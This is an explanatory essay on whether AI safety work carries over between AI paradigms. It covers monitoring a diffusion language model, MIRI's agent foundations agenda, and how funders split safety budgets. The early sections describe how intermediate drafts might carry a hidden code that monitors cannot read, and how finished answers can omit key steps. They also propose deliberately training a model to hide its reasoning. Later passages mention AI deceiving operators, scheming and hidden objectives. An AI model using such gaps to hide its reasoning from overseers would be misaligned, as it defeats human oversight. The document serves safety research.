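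How safe the design is on this measure depends on which assumption is right. Engels and colleagues tested this by limiting the information that the lists of numbers could carry. In one version, each list could distinguish only the eight most probable tokens at its position. In another, it could distinguish only tokens with a probability above 3%, which limits it to 33 at most. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science in both versions, so it evidently does not need the rest of the information for those tasks.

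The remaining tokens could still work as a private code. To check, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts from real conversations and compared its guesses at each round with the text it finally wrote. They counted a guess as interpretable if it matched or was close in meaning to a token in the final text no more than ten positions away. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of guesses were interpretable even in the earliest rounds.

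This test is fairly demanding, although it sounds lenient. At each of 21 positions, it accepts the final token or any of its 50 nearest neighbours in meaning. That makes at most about 1,070 acceptable tokens out of a vocabulary of 262,000, so a random guess would pass less than 1% of the time. The version with eight tokens did worse. By the late rounds, the model often gives one token a high probability, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

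The evidence supports a figure close to 1.1 for DiffusionGemma's ordinary behaviour, but it is weaker for unusual cases because the benchmark results are averages. Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restricted model fails on particular problems, which would be the ones where the hidden information matters.

They also compared how easily a monitor could learn about each model's reasoning from what it wrote. In some tests, they changed the prompt in ways that altered the model's behaviour, then checked whether the monitor could tell. In others, every correct solution had to use one of a few known methods, such as a named theorem, and the monitor looked for signs of the method used. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor, so the comparison may slightly understate how easy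 it is to monitor.

The tests had two large gaps. First, one test was meant to show whether a monitor would notice misbehaviour, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. Second, the tests did not measure reasoning that fits inside a single block, which could be much harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many blocks, and between blocks it works like an ordinary language model, because each finished block becomes readable text that the next one builds on.

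### Reasoning out of order

A person can read every draft without understanding how one led to the next. In an ordinary model, a token can depend only on the tokens before it, so the order of the text partly limits the order of the reasoning. Inside a block, DiffusionGemma's tokens can also depend on later ones, so this limit doesn't apply.

Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth round its best guess was 9. Over the next three rounds it filled in the reasoning further down the canvas, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Someone reading only the finished text might wrongly conclude that the model had made up the justification after settling on the answer.

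Earlier in the same example, the model's prediction was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. A two-digit answer would shift every later word by one place, so for one round the canvas held a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the sentence. An overseer can read the competing tokens at each position but may struggle to tell which ones belong together. Here the two versions differed mainly in their spacing. Engels and colleagues suspected that the model might also hold two sentences with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing example.

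Another task shows why a monitor may need to read more than the finished text. The model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers and only then replaced it with "Gold". The answer therefore omits a necessary step. A monitor that read all 12 or so drafts would have seen the 3, but would have had to read at least 12 times as much text.

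Thakoor overstates this research in citing it as evidence that the lists of numbers preserve "the model's algorithmic transparency". Engels and colleagues use the term to mean being able to reconstruct how a model reached its answer, and they found this harder for diffusion models than for ordinary ones. They did show that the readability of each separate draft was largely intact.

They also warn that later diffusion models may be harder to read. DiffusionGemma builds its lists by mixing the numbers that stand for real tokens, which keeps them close to language, but a different design might not. Larger canvases would let more reasoning happen inside one block, and heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers might teach a model to use its internal numbers in less readable ways. DiffusionGemma also began with Gemma 4's weights, so some of its readability may be inherited.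 One experiment they propose is to train a version that reasons strategically between drafts and hides this from its final answer, which would give researchers a known case of hidden reasoning on which to test their tools.

If future drafts become unreadable, overseers will need tools that work directly on the internal numbers, and the existing ones have had mixed success. Engels and colleagues could read the lists that pass between rounds, but struggled to get the logit lens to work on the layers within a round. Wang and colleagues did better with sparse autoencoders on two other diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, although they stress that the move was "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether to train the autoencoder on positions the model had already filled in or on blank ones, and how to apply a steering vector over 30 rounds instead of in a single pass.

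The features were interpretable, and steering with them often worked better than in ordinary language models. At the deepest layer tested, a score combining the strength of the steering effect with the fluency of the text was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen, a comparable transformer. At one of the middle layers, Qwen did slightly better. Repeating the steering at every round may explain part of the advantage.

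In the early layers of the diffusion models, replacing a model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's approximation of them sometimes improved its predictions. This replacement normally makes predictions worse, and researchers judge how much the approximation has missed by how much worse they get. So although the tool transferred to diffusion models, one of the usual ways of checking it could no longer be interpreted in quite the same way.

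### Whether different networks learn similar representations

All this transfer would be less surprising if networks that learn about the same world come to represent it in similar ways, as Olah's universality claim and Hua's natural representation hypothesis suggest. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a version of this for an idealised case. A language model's final step multiplies its last layer's numbers, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token. Suppose two models give identical scores for every input *x*:

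W₁h₁(x) = W₂h₂(x)

If neither model has redundant dimensions, there must be a single reversible table *M* that converts one model's numbers into the other's:

h₂(x) = M·h₁(x)

For example, one model might store a film's humour and violence as two numbers, while the other stores their sum and difference. The numbers differ but contain the same information, and a probe that finds humour in the first model has an exact counterpart in the second. The result holds regardless of how the two networks work internally. Lee and Kondor also show that, under certain conditions, models whose outputs nearly agree have nearly matching representations.

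The theorem covers only the last layer, where the model has almost finished its computation, but steering in the 2024 experiments worked best in the middle layers. Two networks could compute the same scores in unrelated ways, and overseers most want to understand how a network reaches its scores. Real models of different kinds also disagree far more than the idealised ones.

Experiments supply some of what the theorem leaves out. Lee and Kondor moved safety monitors from one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen, to another, Mistral, without labelled examples from Mistral. They also cite work that transferred probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes in the same family. These results show that representations can survive a change of developer or scale, but they don't test a change of architecture because all the models are transformers. The Mamba circuit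 is better evidence on architecture, though it is only one circuit for one simple task.

Some of the evidence for similarity may also be weaker than it looks. In a common test called stitching, researchers connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple layer, and train that layer to make the combination work. Success is supposed to show that the two networks represent things alike. According to a recent critique that Lee and Kondor mention, comparing the networks' internal numbers directly can be more trustworthy than measuring how well the combination performs. The trained layer might make the second network produce good answers even if the two networks had little in common.

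The architectures also differ. Image networks had no equivalent of attention heads, and a model that writes one token at a time has no obvious equivalent of a diffusion model's half-formed mixture of two sentences. These differences are more in how networks compute than in what they represent, which may be why probes and steering have transferred between architectures more easily than methods for tracing a computation step by step.

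Shared training makes it hard to say how far the similarity extends. Mamba and the transformer it was compared with had learned to predict the same text, and DiffusionGemma started out as Gemma 4. Researchers had to rebuild the most when they moved from image networks to transformers, a move that changed the data and the task as well as the architecture. If LeCun's world models or systems that learn goals before language became the most capable kind of AI, the move to them would probably resemble the move from image networks to transformers more than the move to Mamba.

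## Theory meant to hold for any kind of AI

Interpretability tools have carried over best to networks that share components or training data with the ones they were developed on. A general theory of how any capable agent must reason and make decisions would not depend on that resemblance, so it would apply across the paradigmatic gap that worried Gauthier, even if nobody knew what the next paradigm would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, made the best-known attempt to develop such a theory.

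### MIRI's agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. The problems included how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should decide what to do when others can predict its decisions, how confident it should be of a mathematical fact it hasn't had time to work out, and when it can trust an agent more intelligent than itself. MIRI called this work highly reliable agent design.

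Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of intelligence in general similar to the one Claude Shannon gave of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess move does not follow necessarily from the previous move. In 1950, Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine follows every line of play to its end and works backwards. No computer can search this whole tree of moves, but programmers needed the idea of the tree before they could explain why a practical shortcut should work.

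They also preferred problems that people could not safely leave to AI. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers is a poor choice for designing an AI that has no such reason.

### Logical induction

MIRI's most admired result is about how confident to be in mathematical facts. Ordinary probability theory can describe uncertainty about a coin toss that nobody saw, but not about a fact that a reasoner could work out with enough time. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, and a claim can't be less probable than something that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

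Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the claim a probability of 30% must be willing to buy or sell the share at 30 cents. The definition has three ingredients:

- The market is the reasoner's list of prices, which it revises every day.
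- The deductive process is a program that slowly proves more and more claims.
- A trader is a program that looks at each day's prices and decides what to buy and sell.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Winnings and losses are possible if they are consistent with what the deductive process has established so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

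Suppose a price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader can repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, earning 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. A logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited winnings at limited risk, so its prices must eventually settle. Similarly, suppose shares in claims that some distant digit of π is a 7 keep selling at 30 cents. About one such claim in ten is true, so a trader who sells these shares makes 20 cents on each, on average, and can keep its bets small enough to survive a bad run. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits.

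Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by writing a program for one. The program merges the orders of a growing list of traders, each on a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. The permitted gain halves every day, so its total gain never exceeds $1.

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't depend on how the reasoner works inside, which is the kind of generality MIRI wanted. But Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. They also showed that changing a reasoner's beliefs on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. Any test of a real AI lasts a finite number of days, so no test could show whether the AI is a logical inductor.

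### Dewey's assessment

In 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results, four of which were about uncertainty over mathematical claims. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI at only about 25%, though he accepted that developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason might make catastrophic mistakes. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The obvious candidate for such a description was AIXI, an imaginary agent that no computer can run. It considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the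 simpler ones and acts to maximise its expected reward. Dewey thought that someone might describe a recurrent network as an approximation of such an ideal and still not learn how the network could fail.

Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the theory, which lowered his estimate further. He gave the theory a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work. His final figure was about 10%, because a rival approach, training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, would leave little for the theory to add if it worked.

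Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that AIXI had made little difference because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon better showed what basic theory could do. He also warned that small early mistakes can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later.

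Dewey's rival approach looks much like the preference training that developers later used on language models, which counts in favour of his scepticism. But much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017, so he valued the theory largely as a hedge. He wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, partly because few others would do the work.

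In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction as one of the main reasons for the grant.

### MIRI changes course

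By then, MIRI had moved much of its effort to a more ambitious project. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes a search for new foundations for optimisation that would replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start. MIRI kept the technical details private. Soares presented the project as another way to clear up confusion about intelligence, but it was also an attempt to start a rival paradigm, and its full benefit depended on somebody building powerful AI on the new foundations.

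In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave it up partly because progress was too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explains that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, making it more plausible that people could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. In June 2024, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Abram Demski, who lost his job in the change, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*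 that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

So MIRI's stated reason was mainly lack of time, not that the theory failed to fit language models. A general theory does not help if powerful AI arrives before the theory is ready. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) objected that MIRI was now campaigning for a pause in AI development, which would be valuable precisely because it would give people time for research like this. This is a good objection, but the research gains that time only if a pause happens.

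MIRI gave up two lines of research after years of work on each, so it was evidently not locked in to its own approach. But after giving up the second, it turned mainly to policy rather than to a more promising theory.

### What researchers took up, and what did not fit

The concepts have lasted better than the theorems. Soares and Fallenstein expected advanced agents, by default, to have reasons to deceive their operators and resist changes to their goals. MIRI helped develop the idea of corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction. Developers now test language models for scheming, and one of the questions Paulo and colleagues used to steer recurrent networks was about consenting to a change.

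Soares also warned in 2018 that training a system towards one target could produce a system that pursues another. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control. The experiments that train hidden objectives into language models explore a related concern.

A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) said that many of the team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency". This is an insider's opinion, and it is easier to influence discussions than to produce a working method. In 2017, Dewey noticed that other researchers were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify what people value, but showed little interest in the mathematics of ideal reasoning. The experiments with hidden objectives do not depend on that mathematics either.

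Some of the agenda's assumptions fit language models badly. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to give an AI the goal of making diamonds, defined by their atoms, when the AI might not model the world in terms of atoms. Language models learned human concepts from text, so people can state a goal to them in ordinary words, though this doesn't ensure that the model will pursue it.

Much of the theory also assumed an agent with a utility function, a fixed measure of how good each outcome is. Nobody writes such a function into a language model, and the goals it appears to have can change with its instructions. MIRI's researchers had begun to question this assumption by 2020, when Demski chose an essay against utility functions as one of his highlights of the year. The criticism that the theory assumes unlimited computation applies to AIXI but less to logical induction, which was an attempt to avoid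 that assumption.

### Wentworth's advice

John Wentworth, who thought Olah's team had restarted from nearly nothing on transformers, recommends looking for principles that will survive the next change of paradigm. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a quantity that never changes. If the laws are the same everywhere, momentum is conserved, and if they are the same at all times, energy is conserved. Noether proved this for classical physics, and the principle also holds in quantum mechanics, though it needs a different proof there.

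Wentworth does not try to identify the next paradigm directly because he thinks he lacks the information to do so. Knowing where a framework fails still leaves too many possible replacements, and lasting principles help narrow them down. Einstein, for instance, drew on the existing mathematics of electromagnetism when he developed special relativity.

Wentworth applies this advice to his own work. He uses ordinary probability theory even though it assumes a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, a flaw that logical induction was meant to fix. He expects his results to survive in some form once someone finds a better framework.

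Lasting principles are harder to recognise in advance. Wentworth suggests trusting one's instincts and favouring what is simple and general. But the assumption that speeds add up was also simple and general, and physicists had to abandon it when they accepted relativity. Noether's theorem is an example chosen with hindsight, as is preference training from among the alignment methods of 2017.

### The Telephone Theorem

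One principle that Wentworth expects to last comes from his essay *Information at a distance is mediated by deterministic constraints*. In the game of Telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, so the original message M₀ is followed by versions M₁, M₂ and so on. Each version depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it, so the amount of information each version carries about M₀ can never rise. It also can't drop below zero, so it must level off.

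Once it has levelled off, passing the message on loses nothing. Wentworth proves that this requires some feature of each message, written *f*, that always matches a feature of the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

The proof defines *f* as the probabilities that a listener should give to each possible original after hearing only that version. If the next version contains the same information about the original, the next listener must arrive at the same probabilities. The two features therefore always agree, and they contain all the information about M₀ that remains in the messages.

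Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each player has a 10% chance of switching it. After ten players, the message matches the original about 55% of the time, and after twenty about 51%, barely better than a guess. If every player also preserves the volume of the whisper exactly, the last player still knows how loud the first whisper was.

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so information about where each one started soon disappears. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. People describe a gas using these quantities or equivalent ones.

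The match between one message and the next only needs to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 cm per cut. Individual pieces become less accurate, but the average length changes less with each generation and typically stays within about 1 cm of the original, even after many generations.

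Wentworth believes that most concepts people use are summaries of information that survives over a distance in this way. If so, other intelligent systems would have a reason to learn similar concepts, whatever their architecture. That would support the natural representation hypothesis, which gives Hua some hope.

The theorem proves much less. The comment *Uncharitable Summary* calls the mathematics "pretty tautological" because it mostly shows that a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking by large steps forever. Another reader pointed out that everything a person sees counts as information from a distance, yet a person's model of the world contains far less of it. The theorem limits what information can reach a distant observer, but it doesn't determine which part a particular AI will learn or how the AI will store it. An overseer needs to know both to find a concept inside a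 network.

### Whether generality is a hedge

*Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of Dewey's assessment, quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who argued that MIRI's work was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This is a sensible argument for pursuing the work as a hedge, but it implies that the theory has assumptions of its own.

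*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) examines several arguments that supporters make for research on highly reliable agent designs. Two of them have very different implications for a change of paradigm. One is that clearer concepts would help people building any kind of AI predict and fix safety problems. Research on such concepts could be a hedge against a paradigm change, and corrigibility is a modest example. The other is that a precise theory would let people build an agent they understand. That helps only if developers adopt the design, so it is a bet on a particular paradigm, just as research on transformers is.

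Dewey and Wentworth both suggest ways to check whether a theory is general. Dewey argued that if a theory is going to apply to advanced AI, some of it should already apply to current systems. For interpretability research, Wentworth wants a principle to be useful for at least both image networks and language models. Logical induction does badly on such tests, but corrigibility does fairly well because researchers can ask about it in both transformers and recurrent networks.

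Dewey's test could be too strict for research meant as a hedge, because a future AI that planned explicitly towards a written-down goal might fit MIRI's mathematics much better than a language model does. But anyone who defends the theory this way gives up the claim that it holds for any kind of AI, and needs to say which kind it does hold for and how likely developers are to build it.

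## Dividing a research budget between paradigms

Dewey was judging a single organisation when he backed MIRI's theory as a hedge. A funder dividing a budget across the whole field has to decide what share should go to work that would matter mainly if powerful AI were not a language model. That depends on the odds of a paradigm change, how much existing work would transfer, and how much researchers can usefully do in advance.

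### Where the money goes now

One funder, Coefficient Giving, makes most of these decisions. It funded MIRI under its former name, Open Philanthropy. It supplied about 70% of the money that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, according to rough estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

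These totals cover much more than alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants.

The large funders' announcements do not break spending down by AI paradigm, so outsiders have to infer how much goes to alternatives to the current one. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of these areas concern language models, and include finding inputs that make a model misbehave and checking its chain of thought for hidden meanings. On a generous reading, three areas do not need a language model: the theory of how trained systems generalise, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The funder set a "high bar" for two of those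 three. It also set one for more transparent architectures, an area where it still asked for new kinds of language model.

Setting a high bar for unusual proposals doesn't necessarily mean a funder thinks poorly of them, since they are hard to judge. But Open Philanthropy also said that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well. Evaluators are most likely to know the areas where many people already work, so this is a small example of increasing returns.

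The largest recent grant goes in the other direction. Coefficient Giving is giving $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. Resolution plans several lines of research, including learning theory, game theory and the use of AI to oversee AI. Much of this theory applies to any system that learns. But Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years and wants its results to influence today's models, so the grant is only partly a hedge against those models being replaced.

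A generous estimate of Coefficient Giving's hedge for 2026 would count all of Resolution's grant, plus $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Together, the two make up 17% of $1 billion. Other grants might raise that share, but the true figure is probably lower because much of Resolution's work assumes neural networks.

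UK AISI's own fund, the Alignment Project, is much smaller and more varied. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI chose research areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, from which it picked 60 projects in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One project will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Another will test a new training algorithm, partly on a transformer's attention layers, though the algorithm might work on other networks.

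UK AISI had planned a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to make other academic grants. If a hedge is funded for only one round, the money may run out before the researchers have made much progress.

The third funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), changed direction partway through. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme originally intended to show that AI could work in critical settings under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA set aside £18 million for a team to develop the specialised machine learning this required, but cancelled that part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to acquire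 many of the necessary abilities anyway. Progress in the leading paradigm had made a separate effort look less worthwhile, much as in Arthur's model.

ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. These tools should remain useful after a change of paradigm, because a proof checker gives the same result whether a language model, another kind of AI or a person wrote the proof. They can guarantee properties of the software an AI writes, but not that the AI has good goals. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), lists as an open question how well alignment methods will generalise across "paradigm changes". ARIA also makes smaller grants for general theory. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* includes Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, which approaches alignment through the mathematics of learning.

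### A budget of 100

A simple model shows what a sensible hedge depends on. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A funder has 100 units of effort to spend. There is a 70% chance that the current paradigm is the one that matters, meaning that the first dangerously powerful AI belongs to it, and a 30% chance that another paradigm is. In either case, the chance that alignment research succeeds is:

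1 − e^(−effort/50)

So 50 units of effort give a 63% chance of success and 100 units give 86%. A fraction *t* of the work on the current paradigm transfers to the other one. If the funder spends *x* on the current paradigm and 100 − *x* on the hedge, the other paradigm gets 100 − *x* + *tx* units of useful effort, and the overall chance of success is:

0.7 × (1 − e^(−x/50)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100 − x + tx)/50))

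Each extra unit of effort removes about 2% of whatever chance of failure remains. Moving a unit to the hedge therefore costs 2% of 0.7 times the chance of failure on the current paradigm. It gains 2% of 0.3 × (1 − *t*) times the chance of failure on the other one. The factor 1 − *t* is there because the unit would have contributed *t* to the other paradigm anyway. At the best split, the cost and the gain are equal:

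0.7 × e^(−x/50) = 0.3 × (1 − t) × e^(−(100 − (1 − t)x)/50)

Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives:

x = [100 + 50 × ln(7 / (3(1 − t)))] / (2 − t)

If this comes to more than 100, the whole budget should go to the current paradigm.

| Share that transfers (t) | Current paradigm | Hedge | Chance of success with this split | Chance of success with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 29 | 66.3% | 60.5% |
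| 0.1 | 78 | 22 | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 85 | 15 | 71.4% | 70.4% |
| 0.3 | 94 | 6 | 74.2% | 74.1% |
| 0.36 or more | 100 | 0 | 75.9% or more | 75.9% or more |

As more of the work transfers, the benefit of hedging shrinks faster than the size of the best hedge. When a fifth of the work transfers, the best hedge is still 15 units, about half what it would be with no transfer, but it raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. A funder who is fairly confident that some work will transfer loses little by choosing the wrong split.

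The odds affect the split as much as transfer does. If the two paradigms are equally likely to matter, the 7/3 in the formula becomes 1. The hedge then gets about 25 units at *t* = 0.36, the value where it had just disappeared under the earlier odds.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. If no research transfers between paradigms, a hedge is worth funding only once the chance of failure on the current paradigm has fallen to 3/7, or 43%. That takes about 42 units, and the funder should divide any money beyond that equally between the paradigms. The share spent on hedging should therefore rise as a field's budget grows, which is a reason for Coefficient Giving to revisit the question as its spending triples.

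A harder problem has the opposite effect. If success took three times as much effort, 100 units would still leave a 51% chance of failure on the current paradigm, and it would be best not to hedge. People who think alignment is very hard often want more variety in research, but in this model they would need another reason for it, such as doubt that more effort on current methods would help at all.

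### When nobody can name the alternative

The model assumes that a unit of effort achieves as much on the other paradigm as on the current one. This overstates the value of hedging, because researchers can test ideas on language models today but have no example of an unknown successor. If hedging is only half as productive and no work on the current paradigm transfers to the other, the best hedge falls from 29 units to 15. If more than about 11% transfers, it falls to zero.

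The case for hedging is weaker if there are several possible successors. Suppose the 30% is split among three paradigms with a 10% chance each, and work on one is useless for the others. Even if hedging is fully productive, the funder should then spend about 98 units on the current paradigm and divide the other 2 among the three. An advocate of one alternative has to show that it is much more likely than the rest.

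This strengthens the case for general theory. A theory that helped with all three successors, at half the usual productivity, should receive 15 units, whereas three specialised programmes together should receive only 2. MIRI's experience, however, gives reason to doubt that any theory is that general.

Small hedges also do badly if new research areas need set-up work. In the formula, the first unit of effort is the most productive, but a new field may need software, experiments and trained people before it produces anything. If the first 16 or so units of the hedge went on this work, the hedge would no longer be worthwhile, even with no transfer. A funder would then do better to fund one serious alternative or none than to give small grants to many.

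### Keeping money back

A funder could also wait to see which paradigm matters, then spend the remaining money on it. Suppose money spent then achieves a fraction *d* of what it would achieve today. Splitting one unit of money equally between the paradigms now buys half a unit of effort on each, while holding it back buys *d* units on whichever one turns out to matter. If no work transfers between paradigms, waiting is therefore better than splitting when *d* is more than one half. If a fifth of the work on the current paradigm transfers to the other, the threshold rises to about 56%, because that work is partly useful even if the other paradigm turns out to matter.

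Funders can move money quickly. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's 12 days after the first conversation. Recruiting people takes longer. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, and says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found new organisations already limits how much money funders can use. Coefficient Giving also argues that money is worth more today than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

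Money spent late might be worth well over half as much as money spent early if it pays for rerunning existing experiments on a new system, but much less if it pays for building a research group from nothing. Researchers who now work on language models are also a kind of reserve, provided they can switch to the new system.

Money held in reserve for a new paradigm is useful only if there is enough time to do the research once the paradigm appears. Extra money can't always speed up the research enough. Suppose a research programme would take one team ten years, three of them spent on steps that must be done in sequence. Extra teams can share the other seven years' work, but the programme will still take at least three years. If a new paradigm becomes dangerous two years after it appears, a programme started when it appears will finish too late.

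A hedge can therefore leave out experiments that many people can run in parallel, since those can wait until the new system exists. It should include work that depends on a long series of ideas, which has to start early. That work may need only a few people, so steady funding for a small group could be better than one large round of grants. Automated research might speed up the steps. Resolution is betting on this, although it says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

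### Why researchers crowd together

Thousands of researchers choose their own topics, so the split between paradigms may differ from the one a single planner would choose as best. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 1987 that competing research teams tend to pick projects that are too similar, because each team cares about its share of the credit, even though society benefits whichever team succeeds.

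Suppose two teams can each work on approach A, which has a 60% chance of success, or approach B, which has an independent 25% chance. Teams on the same approach succeed or fail together, and those that succeed split one prize equally. If both choose A, each can expect 30% of the prize. A team that moved to B would win the whole prize if only B worked and half if both did, an average of 17.5%. Neither team moves, although having one on each approach would raise the chance that somebody succeeds from 60% to 70%.

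The philosopher Philip Kitcher drew a more hopeful conclusion in 1990. A scientific community often does better if some members pursue a theory they consider less promising, and he argued that ambition can lead them to do so, because each person can expect less credit for working on a crowded approach. If the example had ten teams instead of two and all of them worked on A, each could expect 6% of the prize. A team that moved to B could expect 11.5%, so one team would move, but a second would gain nothing by following it.

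On this argument, crowding in language model research should itself push some researchers into other areas. This will happen only if success there earns comparable credit. A researcher on an unusual topic may find fewer jobs, fewer qualified reviewers and a higher bar for grants, which would cancel the advantage of having fewer rivals. Funders can restore that advantage, as AISI tried to do by choosing neglected areas.

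Communication can also reduce variety. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose repeatedly between two methods, as in Cowan's bandit problem, but who also see their colleagues' results. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky ones can make the whole community drop the better method. Groups in which each scientist hears from only a few others take longer to agree but are more often right, because some members keep testing the unpopular method. Zollman wanted this diversity to be temporary, because scientists who were both isolated and stubborn could go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the question. In later simulations by other philosophers, isolation helped mainly when it was hard to tell which method was better, as is probably the case for most approaches to alignment.

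Resolution faces this trade-off. It wants researchers with different approaches in the same building, because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would get few chances to build on each other's work before superintelligence arrives. It also believes that safety research inside AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and worries that the same could happen at Resolution. To prevent this, it will give each research director substantial control over hiring and research direction. That might preserve enough variety, but the directors will all report to Irving and, at first, depend on a single funder.

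### The case for concentrating on language models

One can accept this theory and still argue for spending nearly the whole budget on language models. Christiano argued that the current paradigm is more likely to be the one that matters if powerful AI arrives soon, and Coefficient Giving says that many experts now think transformative AI might arrive within a few years. If the current paradigm has more than an 88% chance of being the one that matters, the best budget in this model includes no hedge, even if no research transfers between paradigms. At 80%, it includes none if hedging is half as productive as ordinary work.

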